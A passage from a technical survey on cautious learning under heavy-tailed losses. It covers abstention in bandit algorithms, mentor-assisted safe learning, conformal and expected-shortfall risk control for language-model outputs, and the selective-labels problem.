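| 1 | T^0.67 | 24 million |
| 2 | T^0.75 | about 10²⁰ |
| 10 | T^0.92 | about 10³⁹⁰ |

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their rates are poor in high dimensions, which is standard for problems of this kind. For a system whose inputs are images or text, the theorem shows that cautious learning is possible in principle but gives no useful estimate of what it would require.

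### Simulations

In the paper's appendix, Liaw and Plaut test their algorithm on one-dimensional inputs over up to 500,000 rounds. The inputs come from either a normal distribution with a variance of 5 or a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1. The average reward of committing is either 1 everywhere or 1 − |x|. In the second case, the system should commit only within 1 unit of the origin. They compare their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm that divides the inputs into bins but has no trusted region. They ran each method ten times.

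They present the results as curves. The expected regret of the two fixed policies after 500,000 rounds can be calculated directly from the set-up, and the last two columns give the reported outcomes for the learning algorithms.

| Inputs | Reward for committing | Always commit | Always abstain | Lipschitz UCB1 | Cautious algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 500,000 | good | good |
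| Cauchy | 1 | 0 | 500,000 | good | good |
| Normal | 1 − \|x\| | 480,000 | 88,000 | good | good |
| Cauchy | 1 − \|x\| | infinite | 140,000 | very poor | good |

Only the setting in the last row requires caution. Lipschitz UCB1 tries committing in every bin it encounters, however far the bin is from the origin. The most distant of 500,000 Cauchy inputs is typically about 460,000 units from the origin, so a single commit on it loses more than three times as much as abstaining for the whole run. Normal inputs hardly ever go beyond 13 units, and Lipschitz UCB1 does well on them without any protection.

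In the second row, about 4.8% of Cauchy inputs fall outside the trusted region. The cautious algorithm abstains on them, even though committing would have been right every time, and misses a reward of about 24,000.

Liaw and Plaut offer these simulations as an aid to intuition, not as a rigorous test. They looked for another risk-sensitive algorithm to include but found none that allowed a fair comparison. The simulations also suit the method because harm increases steadily with distance from the origin, whereas real systems can fail on inputs that look ordinary.

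### Unfamiliar inputs and rare disasters

Outside the trusted region, the system abstains without estimating an error probability, an average cost or a tail index. It uses only the input's distance from the origin, because the possible loss grows with that distance. This avoids the estimation problems that heavy-tailed costs cause for Chow's rule. However, the system also handles an unfamiliar postcode and an unfamiliar drug dose the same way if they are equally far from the origin.

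On familiar inputs, the algorithm is designed to make the same decisions as Chow's rule. In the running example, committing has an average reward of 0.8 on routine requests and 0.5 on rare ones, so a system familiar with both should always commit. The 0.05% chance of scoring −999 matters only because it lowers the average.

If the rare requests lay outside the trusted region, the system would abstain on all 100, as the cautious operator wanted. It would do so because nobody has seen such requests before, not because an error on them costs 1,000. The theory's criterion is still expected regret. The extra abstentions guard against the worst reward function that L allows, so the theory supports them only where the reward function is still unknown.

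The algorithm can even commit too often on familiar inputs that have a small chance of disaster. Suppose the error probability on rare requests is 0.5% instead of 0.05%. The average reward of committing is then 1 − 5 = −4, so the system should abstain. In the earlier table, seven commits were enough to detect an average of −4, but the noise there had a standard deviation of 1. Here, the noise includes occasional drops of 1,000, and the smallest σ that satisfies the theorem's assumptions is about 306. With T = 10,000, the system would need more than 400,000 commits on such requests to identify them as harmful, but it has only 100.

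Even a disaster would not make the system abstain. If the first commit on a rare request scored −999, the noise margin would still be about 2,650, keeping the upper bound well above zero. The system would commit on all 100 requests and lose 400 on average. It would learn to abstain given enough rounds, but an operator with a single batch would do better to rely on prior knowledge of the costs.

The proof also requires the noise to be subgaussian, meaning that its extreme values are at least as rare as those of some normal distribution. Power-law noise does not meet this condition. The theorem therefore allows heavy tails in the distance of inputs but not in the losses from repeated errors on one kind of input. The published tail indices for cyber incidents and bank operations describe such losses.

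### What the algorithm needs to know

The algorithm requires L and σ as inputs, and Liaw and Plaut admit that these may be unknown. It also requires the number of rounds, but that requirement can be removed by the standard method of restarting the algorithm with twice as many rounds each time the rounds run out.

The theorem assumes that inputs are independent draws from one distribution, but real inputs may drift or depend on earlier ones. It also assumes that rewards change smoothly with the input, but a small change in a request can turn a harmless answer into a dangerous one. Liaw and Plaut suggest relaxing these assumptions in future work. They also note that the algorithm wastes information, because results in one bin are evidence about neighbouring bins, and good results near the edge of the trusted region could justify extending it.

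The radius is 9.2 for 10,000 requests and 13.8 for a million, so a system with a longer planned life will try riskier inputs. The radius also depends on the unit of distance. If engineers measured distance in kilometres instead of metres, L would be a thousand times larger and the same radius would admit losses a thousand times as great. The theorem would still hold as T grows, but for any real deployment engineers still have to decide how large a loss is acceptable and choose the scale to match.

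A longer run justifies a larger radius because later gains can offset an early loss. A loss of 10,000 cancels the most a system could gain in 10,000 rounds, but it is minor over 10 billion rounds. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is permanently irreparable. The model has no equivalent of a business closing, and they suggest representing such events as states that the system can never leave.

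### When ordinary exploration is enough

Heavy tails alone do not make trial and error unsafe. In *Bandits with heavy tail*, Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012) studied choosing among a fixed set of actions whose rewards may have infinite variance. They assumed a finite moment of order 1 + ε, which for a power law means a tail index above 1 + ε. Their algorithm tries every action and replaces the ordinary average with a more robust estimate, such as the median of averages taken over separate blocks of observations.

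The regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but heavier tails slow learning. Halving the difference between two actions multiplies the trials needed to tell them apart by 4 if the variance is finite, and by 8 if ε = 0.5. The learner can tolerate trying a bad action because its expected regret is finite, even if an individual result is terrible.

Do and Nguyen (2026) weaken the assumptions further in *Visible Tails*. They obtain logarithmic regret when rewards have a finite mean but possibly no finite higher moment. They require that the contribution of rare, large rewards to the best action's mean be at most a known multiple of what the spread of its other rewards would suggest. They worry about overlooking an action with rare, enormous gains, whereas an operator deciding whether to abstain worries about rare, enormous losses.

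*Contextual Bandits for Unbounded Context Distributions* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2024) is the closest comparison, since it also combines heavy-tailed inputs with rewards that change at a limited rate. Its algorithms are optimistic and will try any action on a distant input. This works because the paper assumes a fixed maximum for the difference between the best and worst actions on every input. For one-dimensional Cauchy inputs, the method's regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3), against T/ln T for the cautious algorithm. Zhao and colleagues point out that without the maximum, the gap between actions could widen as inputs become rarer, so wrong choices would cause large losses where data are scarce.

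Learning by trial and error is therefore reasonable when something limits the loss on an unfamiliar input, as a maximum transfer size does for a bank.

### Asking a mentor

Liaw and Plaut leave out human help because giving every deployed system a supervisor may be impractical. A system with a supervisor, or mentor, can learn by abstaining because it sees what the mentor does.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the reward on each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the system tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all rounds. Regret is the mentor's probability of getting through every round without a catastrophe minus the system's. In the worst case, a system that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

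The proof divides the inputs into many sections and makes one of two actions safe in each, independently of the other sections. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, far fewer than 10,000 questions and L = 1, the system has to guess in most sections, so it is wrong on about half the rounds. A wrong action has an average catastrophe risk of 0.0025%, so over about 500,000 wrong actions, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about four in a million.

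The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if there were no catastrophes. The system uses a standard learning algorithm to propose an action for each input, which keeps the number of mistakes low. It then finds the nearest input on which the mentor chose that action. It takes the action if that input is close enough and otherwise asks the mentor, so any mistakes it makes are small.

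Plaut and colleagues prove that the total regret, not just the average, then approaches zero at a rate of about T^(−1/(2n+1)). The number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 11% of T = 500,000 rounds for one-dimensional inputs (n = 1) but 73% for ten-dimensional ones, so a system with complex inputs may need help most of the time. Each question makes more inputs familiar, whereas under Liaw and Plaut's rule, an input outside the trusted region stays outside for the whole run, even if the system often meets similar inputs.

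That mentor model covers only safety. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to systems that must also earn rewards in an environment where some actions have permanent effects. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, so a system without outside help can only guess. If the system has a mentor, and what is right in one situation is nearly right in similar ones, both its regret and its number of questions can be sublinear.

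Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use beliefs about the world instead of distances. Their agent assigns probabilities to many models of its environment and updates them as it learns. It takes the most probable models that together make up a chosen share of its belief, such as 95%, and picks the policy whose worst result across these models is best. It defers to a mentor when the mentor would do sufficiently better under a randomly drawn pair of models, one of the world and one of the mentor.

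Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it handing over a decision approaches zero. With high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will also never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers could not have described that event in advance. This is closer to what people want from caution about unknown disasters than a limit on distance is. But the rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the true environment must be among the agent's models, and the calculations are intractable in general. The guarantee covers only the agent's own actions, so the mentor may still cause the disaster.

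## Calibrating tail-risk limits for language models

Many operators without a mentor or a useful measure of distance still have a confidence score for each input and a set of past cases with known outcomes. They can use the past cases to choose a cutoff score below which the system abstains, so that losses stay within a target. The cutoff may do worse on new cases, especially if the past cases include no disaster. Conformal risk control adds a margin to account for this, and the size of the margin shows how much evidence a high-stakes decision requires.

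### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a system with an adjustable level of caution, such as a cutoff for abstaining. Each past case has a loss at every level, and no loss can exceed B. Given n past cases and a target a for the average loss, the operator follows four steps.

1. For each level of caution, add up the losses on the n cases.
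2. Add B, as if one more case had the worst possible loss.
3. Divide the sum by n + 1.
4. Choose the least cautious level at which the result is at most a. If there is none, choose the most cautious level.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most a, however poor the underlying model is. The proof uses a hypothetical operator who also knows the next case's losses.

1. This better-informed operator chooses the least cautious level at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most a.
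2. The real operator uses B in place of the unknown loss. B is at least as large, so the real choice is at least as cautious.
3. A case's loss never rises with caution, so the next case loses no more under the real choice than under the imaginary one.
4. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss under the imaginary choice is therefore at most a.

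The proof requires a maximum loss B, exchangeable cases, losses that fall as caution rises, and a most cautious level that meets the target. If an abstention counts as no loss, abstaining on everything meets the target. But if an abstention counts as a loss of d, the loss on a case that the system would have answered correctly rises from 0 to d when the system becomes cautious enough to abstain. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when losses can rise with caution, the expected loss may come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. The operator can therefore apply the procedure only to losses from errors, not to the total cost that Chow's rule minimises.

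Other methods relax this condition. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) run a separate statistical test on each level of caution and keep the levels that pass. Their guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%, instead of on average. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) develops guarantees for the original approach when losses do not fall steadily.

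The original procedure's average loss falls only slightly below the target when B is small relative to the number of past cases. In a test on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 past cases and a target of missing 10% of polyp pixels, it missed 9.87% on average. The gap is larger with only 50 past cases. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) found an average loss of 14.21% against a target of 15% in an image-labelling task. Their refinement, which is never more cautious than the original, raised the average loss to 14.95% and shortened the average list of possible labels from 10.8 to 8.9.

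### How much data high stakes require

Even if every past case had a loss of zero, the procedure would still compare B/(n + 1) with a, so the system can commit only if n + 1 is at least B/a. The version of the theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) likewise assumes that n + 1 exceeds 1/a for losses between 0 and 1.

In the running example, an error on a rare request costs 1,000. The rare requests all look alike to the system, so it must commit on all of them or abstain on all of them. With a target of 1, equal to the abstention cost, the procedure becomes a version of Chow's rule for an operator who does not know the error probability.

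| Past rare cases with known outcomes | Chance that the system commits |
|---|---|
| 998 or fewer | 0% |
| 999 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 97% |

Committing is the right decision here, since its true expected loss is 0.5. But with 100 rare requests in each batch, the operator needs ten batches before the system can commit at all, and a hundred before it does so reliably. For routine requests, where an error costs 10, nine past cases without an error are enough to meet the same target. Pooling both kinds of request would provide more data but limit only the average loss over all requests, to which the rare ones contribute very little.

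The number of past cases the operator needs depends on the worst loss, B, not the average loss. In the variant where one error in 1,000 causes a loss of a million, the model still commits under Chow's rule because the average loss is about the same. But B is now a million, so the operator needs about a million past cases. Collecting them at one batch a day would take 27 years.

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) extend the procedure to expected shortfall in *Conformal Risk Training*. They fix t in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula in advance, using separate data, then replace each loss L with t + (L − t)₊/(1 − β) and transform the worst-case loss B in the same way. If no past case had a loss, the most favourable t is zero, and B becomes B/(1 − β). A tail fraction (1 − β) of 5% therefore multiplies the required number of cases by about 20.

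| Largest possible error cost | Error-free cases needed for an expected loss of 1 | For an expected shortfall of 1, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 199 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 19,999 |
| A million | about a million | about 20 million |
| A billion | about a billion | about 20 billion |
| No limit | no number is enough | no number is enough |

For any fixed set of records, the system abstains on everything once B exceeds a(n + 1), even if the mean error cost is modest. Capping the loss makes the required number of cases finite, but that number is proportional to the cap.

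### Ignorance and aversion

A system may abstain on a rare request because the operator knows too little about the tail or is averse to disaster. The operator can tell these reasons apart by collecting data. The table shows what happens when an error costs 1,000 and the operator sets a target of 1.

| Error probability | What the target limits | With few past cases | With unlimited past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
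| 0.05% | Expected loss | abstain | commit |
| 0.05% | Expected shortfall, worst 5% | abstain | abstain |
| 0.001% | Expected shortfall, worst 5% | abstain | commit |

The extra caution in the first row comes from ignorance and disappears with enough data. In the second row, it comes from risk aversion. The expected shortfall of committing there is 0.5/0.05 = 10, so no amount of data would lead the system to commit.

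Lack of data is a better reason than expected shortfall for treating rare, high-stakes requests differently. Applying expected shortfall to each request separately lowers every abstention threshold by the same factor, whatever the stakes. But the rare requests need a hundred times as much data as the routine ones, and they also arrive more slowly.

An operator can be this cautious while still minimizing expected cost. Suppose the operator initially considers every error probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n cases without an error, the probability of an error on the next case is 1/(n + 2) by Bayes' rule. Under Chow's rule, the system should abstain until the expected cost of answering, 1,000/(n + 2), falls to 1, which takes 998 cases. Conformal risk control requires 999. An operator with good reason to think the system reliable from the start would need fewer cases under Chow's rule,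 but the conformal guarantee does not use such knowledge.

### Tests of expected-shortfall limits

Three papers have put limits on expected shortfall into practice, and they differ in how a system becomes more cautious.

| Method | What the system does to reduce risk | Does it abstain? |
|---|---|---|
| *Conformal Tail Risk Control* (2025) | Filters out replies with high toxicity scores | Only if no reply passes the filter |
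| *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) | Adjusts an output, such as the size of a trade | No, though it can shrink a trade to zero |
| Rockafellar–Uryasev conformal inference (2026) | Filters replies with a cutoff that changes over time | Only if no reply passes the filter |

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) have a language model write several replies to each prompt. They then remove replies whose automated toxicity score exceeds a cutoff. The loss on a prompt is the worst human toxicity rating among the remaining replies, or zero if none remain and the model declines. The operator chooses the loosest cutoff at which an upper confidence limit on expected shortfall stays within the target.

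They tested this on 10,000 prompts with 40 replies each from Llama 2 7B, using 60% of the prompts to set the cutoff. On the other 40%, the method kept expected shortfall within targets ranging from 0.15 to 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, at tail fractions of 50%, 25% and 10%. They used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and a version of it retrained on biased data for the automated score. The test therefore shows that the method can work with a poor filter, but it provides little evidence about human judgements of toxicity.

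The main version's guarantee holds only in the limit of many prompts. Two alternatives have finite-sample guarantees but were more cautious, especially for smaller tails. One of them is more cautious because, with 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, its formula must allow for about 1.8% of prompts having the maximum toxicity. That allowance would take up more than a sixth of a 10% tail and all of a 1% tail, so with a 1% tail the model would have to decline every prompt.

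In practice, the model can keep writing replies until one passes the filter, so a stricter limit mostly adds computing time. Toxicity is an easy case because a new reply may well be harmless, whereas a system deciding whether to approve a dangerous drug dose has no equally good alternative answer. The stakes were also lower than in the running example, since the worst loss was at most seven times the target, compared with 1,000 times for a rare request.

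Yeh and colleagues tested their expected-shortfall method on a battery system that buys and sells electricity. The system forecasts prices, plans its trades and then multiplies them all by a number between 0 and 1. Smaller trades reduce the worst possible loss, so even an operator with few records can trade a little. A system that must either commit or abstain cannot reduce its worst loss this way, because a single commitment exposes it to the full error cost.

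With a limit of 2 on expected shortfall, the battery's average net gain was 8.6 at a tail fraction of 10%, 4.3 at 5% and 1.8 at 1%. Training the price forecaster with the limit in mind, instead of applying the limit afterwards, improved results by 7.2% to 22.6%. The expected shortfall stayed within the limit throughout. But the researchers set B, the upper bound on loss, at 100 because no loss in their training and validation data had exceeded that. An electricity price spike could cause a larger loss, and the guarantee would then no longer hold. Their other experiment, on images of polyps, limited the average share of missed pixels and did not test expected shortfall.

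Neither method covers data that change over time. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, adjust the cutoff after every prompt. They insert the latest loss into the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, tighten the cutoff if the result is above the target and loosen it otherwise. They also update the formula's t as prompts arrive. For any sequence of bounded losses, even one that an adversary chooses, the expected shortfall over T prompts exceeds the target by at most a constant times 1/√T.

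A test with Llama 3.2 3B set a limit of 0.1 on expected shortfall over the worst 15% of prompts and made the replies increasingly toxic over time. An adaptive cutoff kept expected shortfall close to the limit. A fixed cutoff, based on the first 1,000 prompts, kept it far below the limit by filtering out much more than necessary. The fixed cutoff was already safe, so the advantage of adapting was fewer needless rejections.

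The guarantee is weak when the stakes are high. With the proof's constants, the possible excess at a tail fraction of 15% falls below 0.1 only after about 23,000 rounds. For losses of up to 1,000 and a tail fraction of 5%, it would take about 13 billion rounds to fall below 1. These are worst-case figures, and the experiments settled much faster. However, the guarantee can still hold after an early disaster if enough harmless rounds follow.

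### When calibration cannot succeed

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies a stricter target: the average loss over only the inputs the system answers. Under this target, a system cannot offset bad answers by abstaining on many other inputs. A short calculation gives the minimum share of inputs on which the system must abstain.

1. Let μ be the average loss if the system answered everything, M the largest possible loss and p the share of inputs it answers.
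2. The answered inputs contribute at most a · p to μ. The others would have contributed at most M(1 − p).
3. So μ ≤ a · p + M(1 − p), and the share of abstentions, 1 − p, must be at least (μ − a)/(M − a).

Kotte applies this to a task in which models find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. A 72-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 0.24, and a 3-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 0.42. So to meet a target of 0.10, the larger model had to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs and the smaller one on at least 35.6%, regardless of the calibration method.

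For rare disasters, the minimum abstention rate is tiny but misleading. Committing on every rare request has an average loss of 0.5. Reducing this to 0.1 requires abstaining on at least 0.04% of them, which would be enough if the system could tell exactly which requests it was about to get wrong. Since the rare requests all look alike, it would have to abstain on every one. The confidence score limits the system here, as Kotte also found in the experiments, where most scores were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

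Those experiments used six open models and three statistical bounds, and covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. Each bound certifies a cutoff if it shows, with 90% confidence, that the average loss per answer is within the target. The last column comes from applying the bounds' formulas to the rare requests, with a maximum loss of 1,000 and a target of 1.

| Bound | What it uses | Combinations certified | Error-free rare cases needed |
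|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | The range of the losses | 51 (7.1%) | about 1.5 million |
| Bernstein | The range and the variance | 72 (10.1%) | about 7,000 |
| Betting | Each loss in turn | 80 (11.2%) | at least 4,600 |

None of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the test data. Most combinations failed certification because the models' average losses were far above the targets, so the only remedy was to abstain more. The choice of bound matters much more for rare disasters than it did in these experiments, because Hoeffding's bound does not account for how rarely large losses occur.

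The certificates usually failed when the dataset changed. When Kotte set the cutoff on one dataset and used it on another, the average loss per answer exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the cutoff during use, at any of seven speeds, also failed in 14 cases. With a monitor that received the correct answer for every input, including those on which the system abstained, the loss never exceeded the target. The monitor abstained when it could not certify an answer, but on other data where the target was achievable, it still answered 65% to 97% of inputs.

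Kotte proves that this difference is unavoidable. If the data can change arbitrarily and outcomes are observed only for the inputs a system answers, no procedure that ever answers can guarantee the target at all times, because abstaining provides no evidence about whether the next answer will be safe. This result does not apply to the online toxicity method because that method averages over all prompts and counts each abstention as a loss of zero. It can therefore meet its target even if the few replies it does give are bad.

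### Estimating expected shortfall from heavy-tailed losses

All the finite-sample guarantees above require the loss to have a maximum. *Learn then Test* also covers unbounded losses, but only approximately, because it uses the central limit theorem for them. The usual form of that theorem requires a finite variance, and hence a tail index of at least 2.

Mulumudi, Manupriya and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, replace the maximum with a weaker condition. They assume a known limit, M, on the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. For a power law, this average is finite when the tail index is above 1 + λ. With n records, the error in estimated expected shortfall is then at most proportional to

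M^(1/(1+λ)) · n^(−λ/(1+λ)) / (1 − β)

They also prove that no method can improve on this rate for all distributions that meet the condition. The first factor grows with the size of the losses. The second shrinks at almost the same rate as the error in a sample mean, so heavy tails make expected shortfall slower to estimate, just as they do expected cost. Dividing by 1 − β makes the error 20 times as large at a tail fraction of 5%, and the table shows how much extra data is needed to offset that increase.

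| Tail index, approximately | Data needed to offset a 5% tail fraction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 400 times as much |
| 1.5 | 8,000 times |
| 1.2 | 64 million times |
| 1.1 | about 200 trillion times |

An operator who uses expected shortfall because error costs are heavy-tailed therefore needs far more data than one who uses expected cost. If the tail index is 1 or below, the condition fails for every positive λ and the result gives no bound.

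Mulumudi and colleagues also show that the choice between two options can be unstable. They construct cases where one option has a strictly lower expected shortfall, but adding or removing a single record can reverse the estimated ranking. With n records, the probability of such a data set is at least of order n^(1−p), ignoring logarithms, where p is the highest power of the loss with a finite average. At p = 1.1, ten thousand times as many records reduce this bound by a factor of only 2.5.

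One remedy is to cap large losses during estimation. Mulumudi and colleagues achieve the best possible rate with a cap of (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)), which grows with the number of records. This is less arbitrary than a fixed cap because the error it introduces shrinks with more data. But the operator has to know M, which is hard to estimate from records that contain no disaster.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

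A system that abstains also affects its own future records. If a bank refuses a loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, and more records of the same kind do not solve it.

Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, gives an example in which the outcome is known for only a quarter of cases. Half of these known outcomes are 0 and half are 1. One model always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and each error costs 1. The two models have the same error rate on the known cases. If every hidden outcome is 0, the expected shortfall over the worst half of cases is 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second. If every hidden outcome is 1, the figures are reversed. An evaluator therefore could not tell which model is safer, even with unlimited records of this kind.

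Any conclusion requires an assumption about the hidden cases. Mansouri assumes that, among cases with the same recorded features, the odds of an outcome differ between hidden and known cases by at most a factor of Γ. The odds are the same if Γ is 1, while a Γ of 2 allows the odds in hidden cases to be between half and twice those in known ones. Mansouri then derives the exact range of expected shortfalls that fit the data and this assumption.

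In the running example, suppose the system answered some rare requests, with an error probability of 0.05%, and abstained on others that looked the same. With a Γ of 2, the error probability on the requests it abstained on is between 0.025% and 0.1%, which is still within Chow's threshold of 0.1% for committing. With a Γ of 3, it could be as high as 0.15%, so the operator can no longer tell from the records whether the system should commit. The operator has to choose Γ based on what they know about why the system abstained.

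In a simulation, adding records narrowed Mansouri's confidence range for expected shortfall but did not reduce the part of its width caused by hidden outcomes. The width fell from 0.614 with 1,000 records to 0.147 with 100,000, and hidden outcomes accounted for 0.095 of the remaining width.

Real loan data suggest that the problem can change which model looks safest. Mansouri compared three models on 390,644 applications to the lender LendingClub, of which 53,367 led to loans with known outcomes. On those loans alone, a model that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest expected shortfall over the worst 5% of cases, at 0.66. Over all applicants, its estimated expected shortfall was 0.81, the highest of the three, even with Γ at 1. This estimate relies heavily on extrapolation, because nearly half the applicants had recorded credit scores below 660 and no one in that group received a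 loan.

Revealing some of the hidden outcomes narrows the range of possible tail losses. Mansouri ranks cases by the difference in loss between their possible outcomes, multiplied by the uncertainty about which will occur and divided by the cost of finding out. In a test that concealed known repayment outcomes, revealing about 16% of them in this order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity in a fixed model's tail losses. Revealing the same share at random removed 16%.

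The ranking favours high-stakes cases. With Γ = 2, the expected loss from committing on a hidden rare request has a range of about 0.75, compared with 0.29 for a routine one. Checking the rare request is therefore worth about 2.6 times as much if both checks require the same resources. However, the theory assumes the revealed share of the loss is known exactly. With an error probability of 0.05%, a few hundred checks will usually find no error, so the operator still needs thousands of cases.

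A useless model can also have a precisely known tail risk. In Mansouri's loan test, a forecast that always put the chance of default at 50% had a loss of 0.25 whatever happened, so its expected shortfall was known to be exactly 0.25. The trained models had a much higher expected shortfall, about 0.85, although their average losses were only about 0.135. A limit on tail risk alone would therefore favour the 50% forecast, just as it would favour abstaining on everything.

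Handing abstained cases to people can avoid the selective-labels problem. The operator compares the answer the system would have given with the person's decision, which provides outcomes for these cases without exposing anyone to the system's errors. This works only if the person is much more reliable than the system. If the system errs on 0.05% of rare requests and the person on 0.04%, nearly half of their disagreements will be the person's mistakes.
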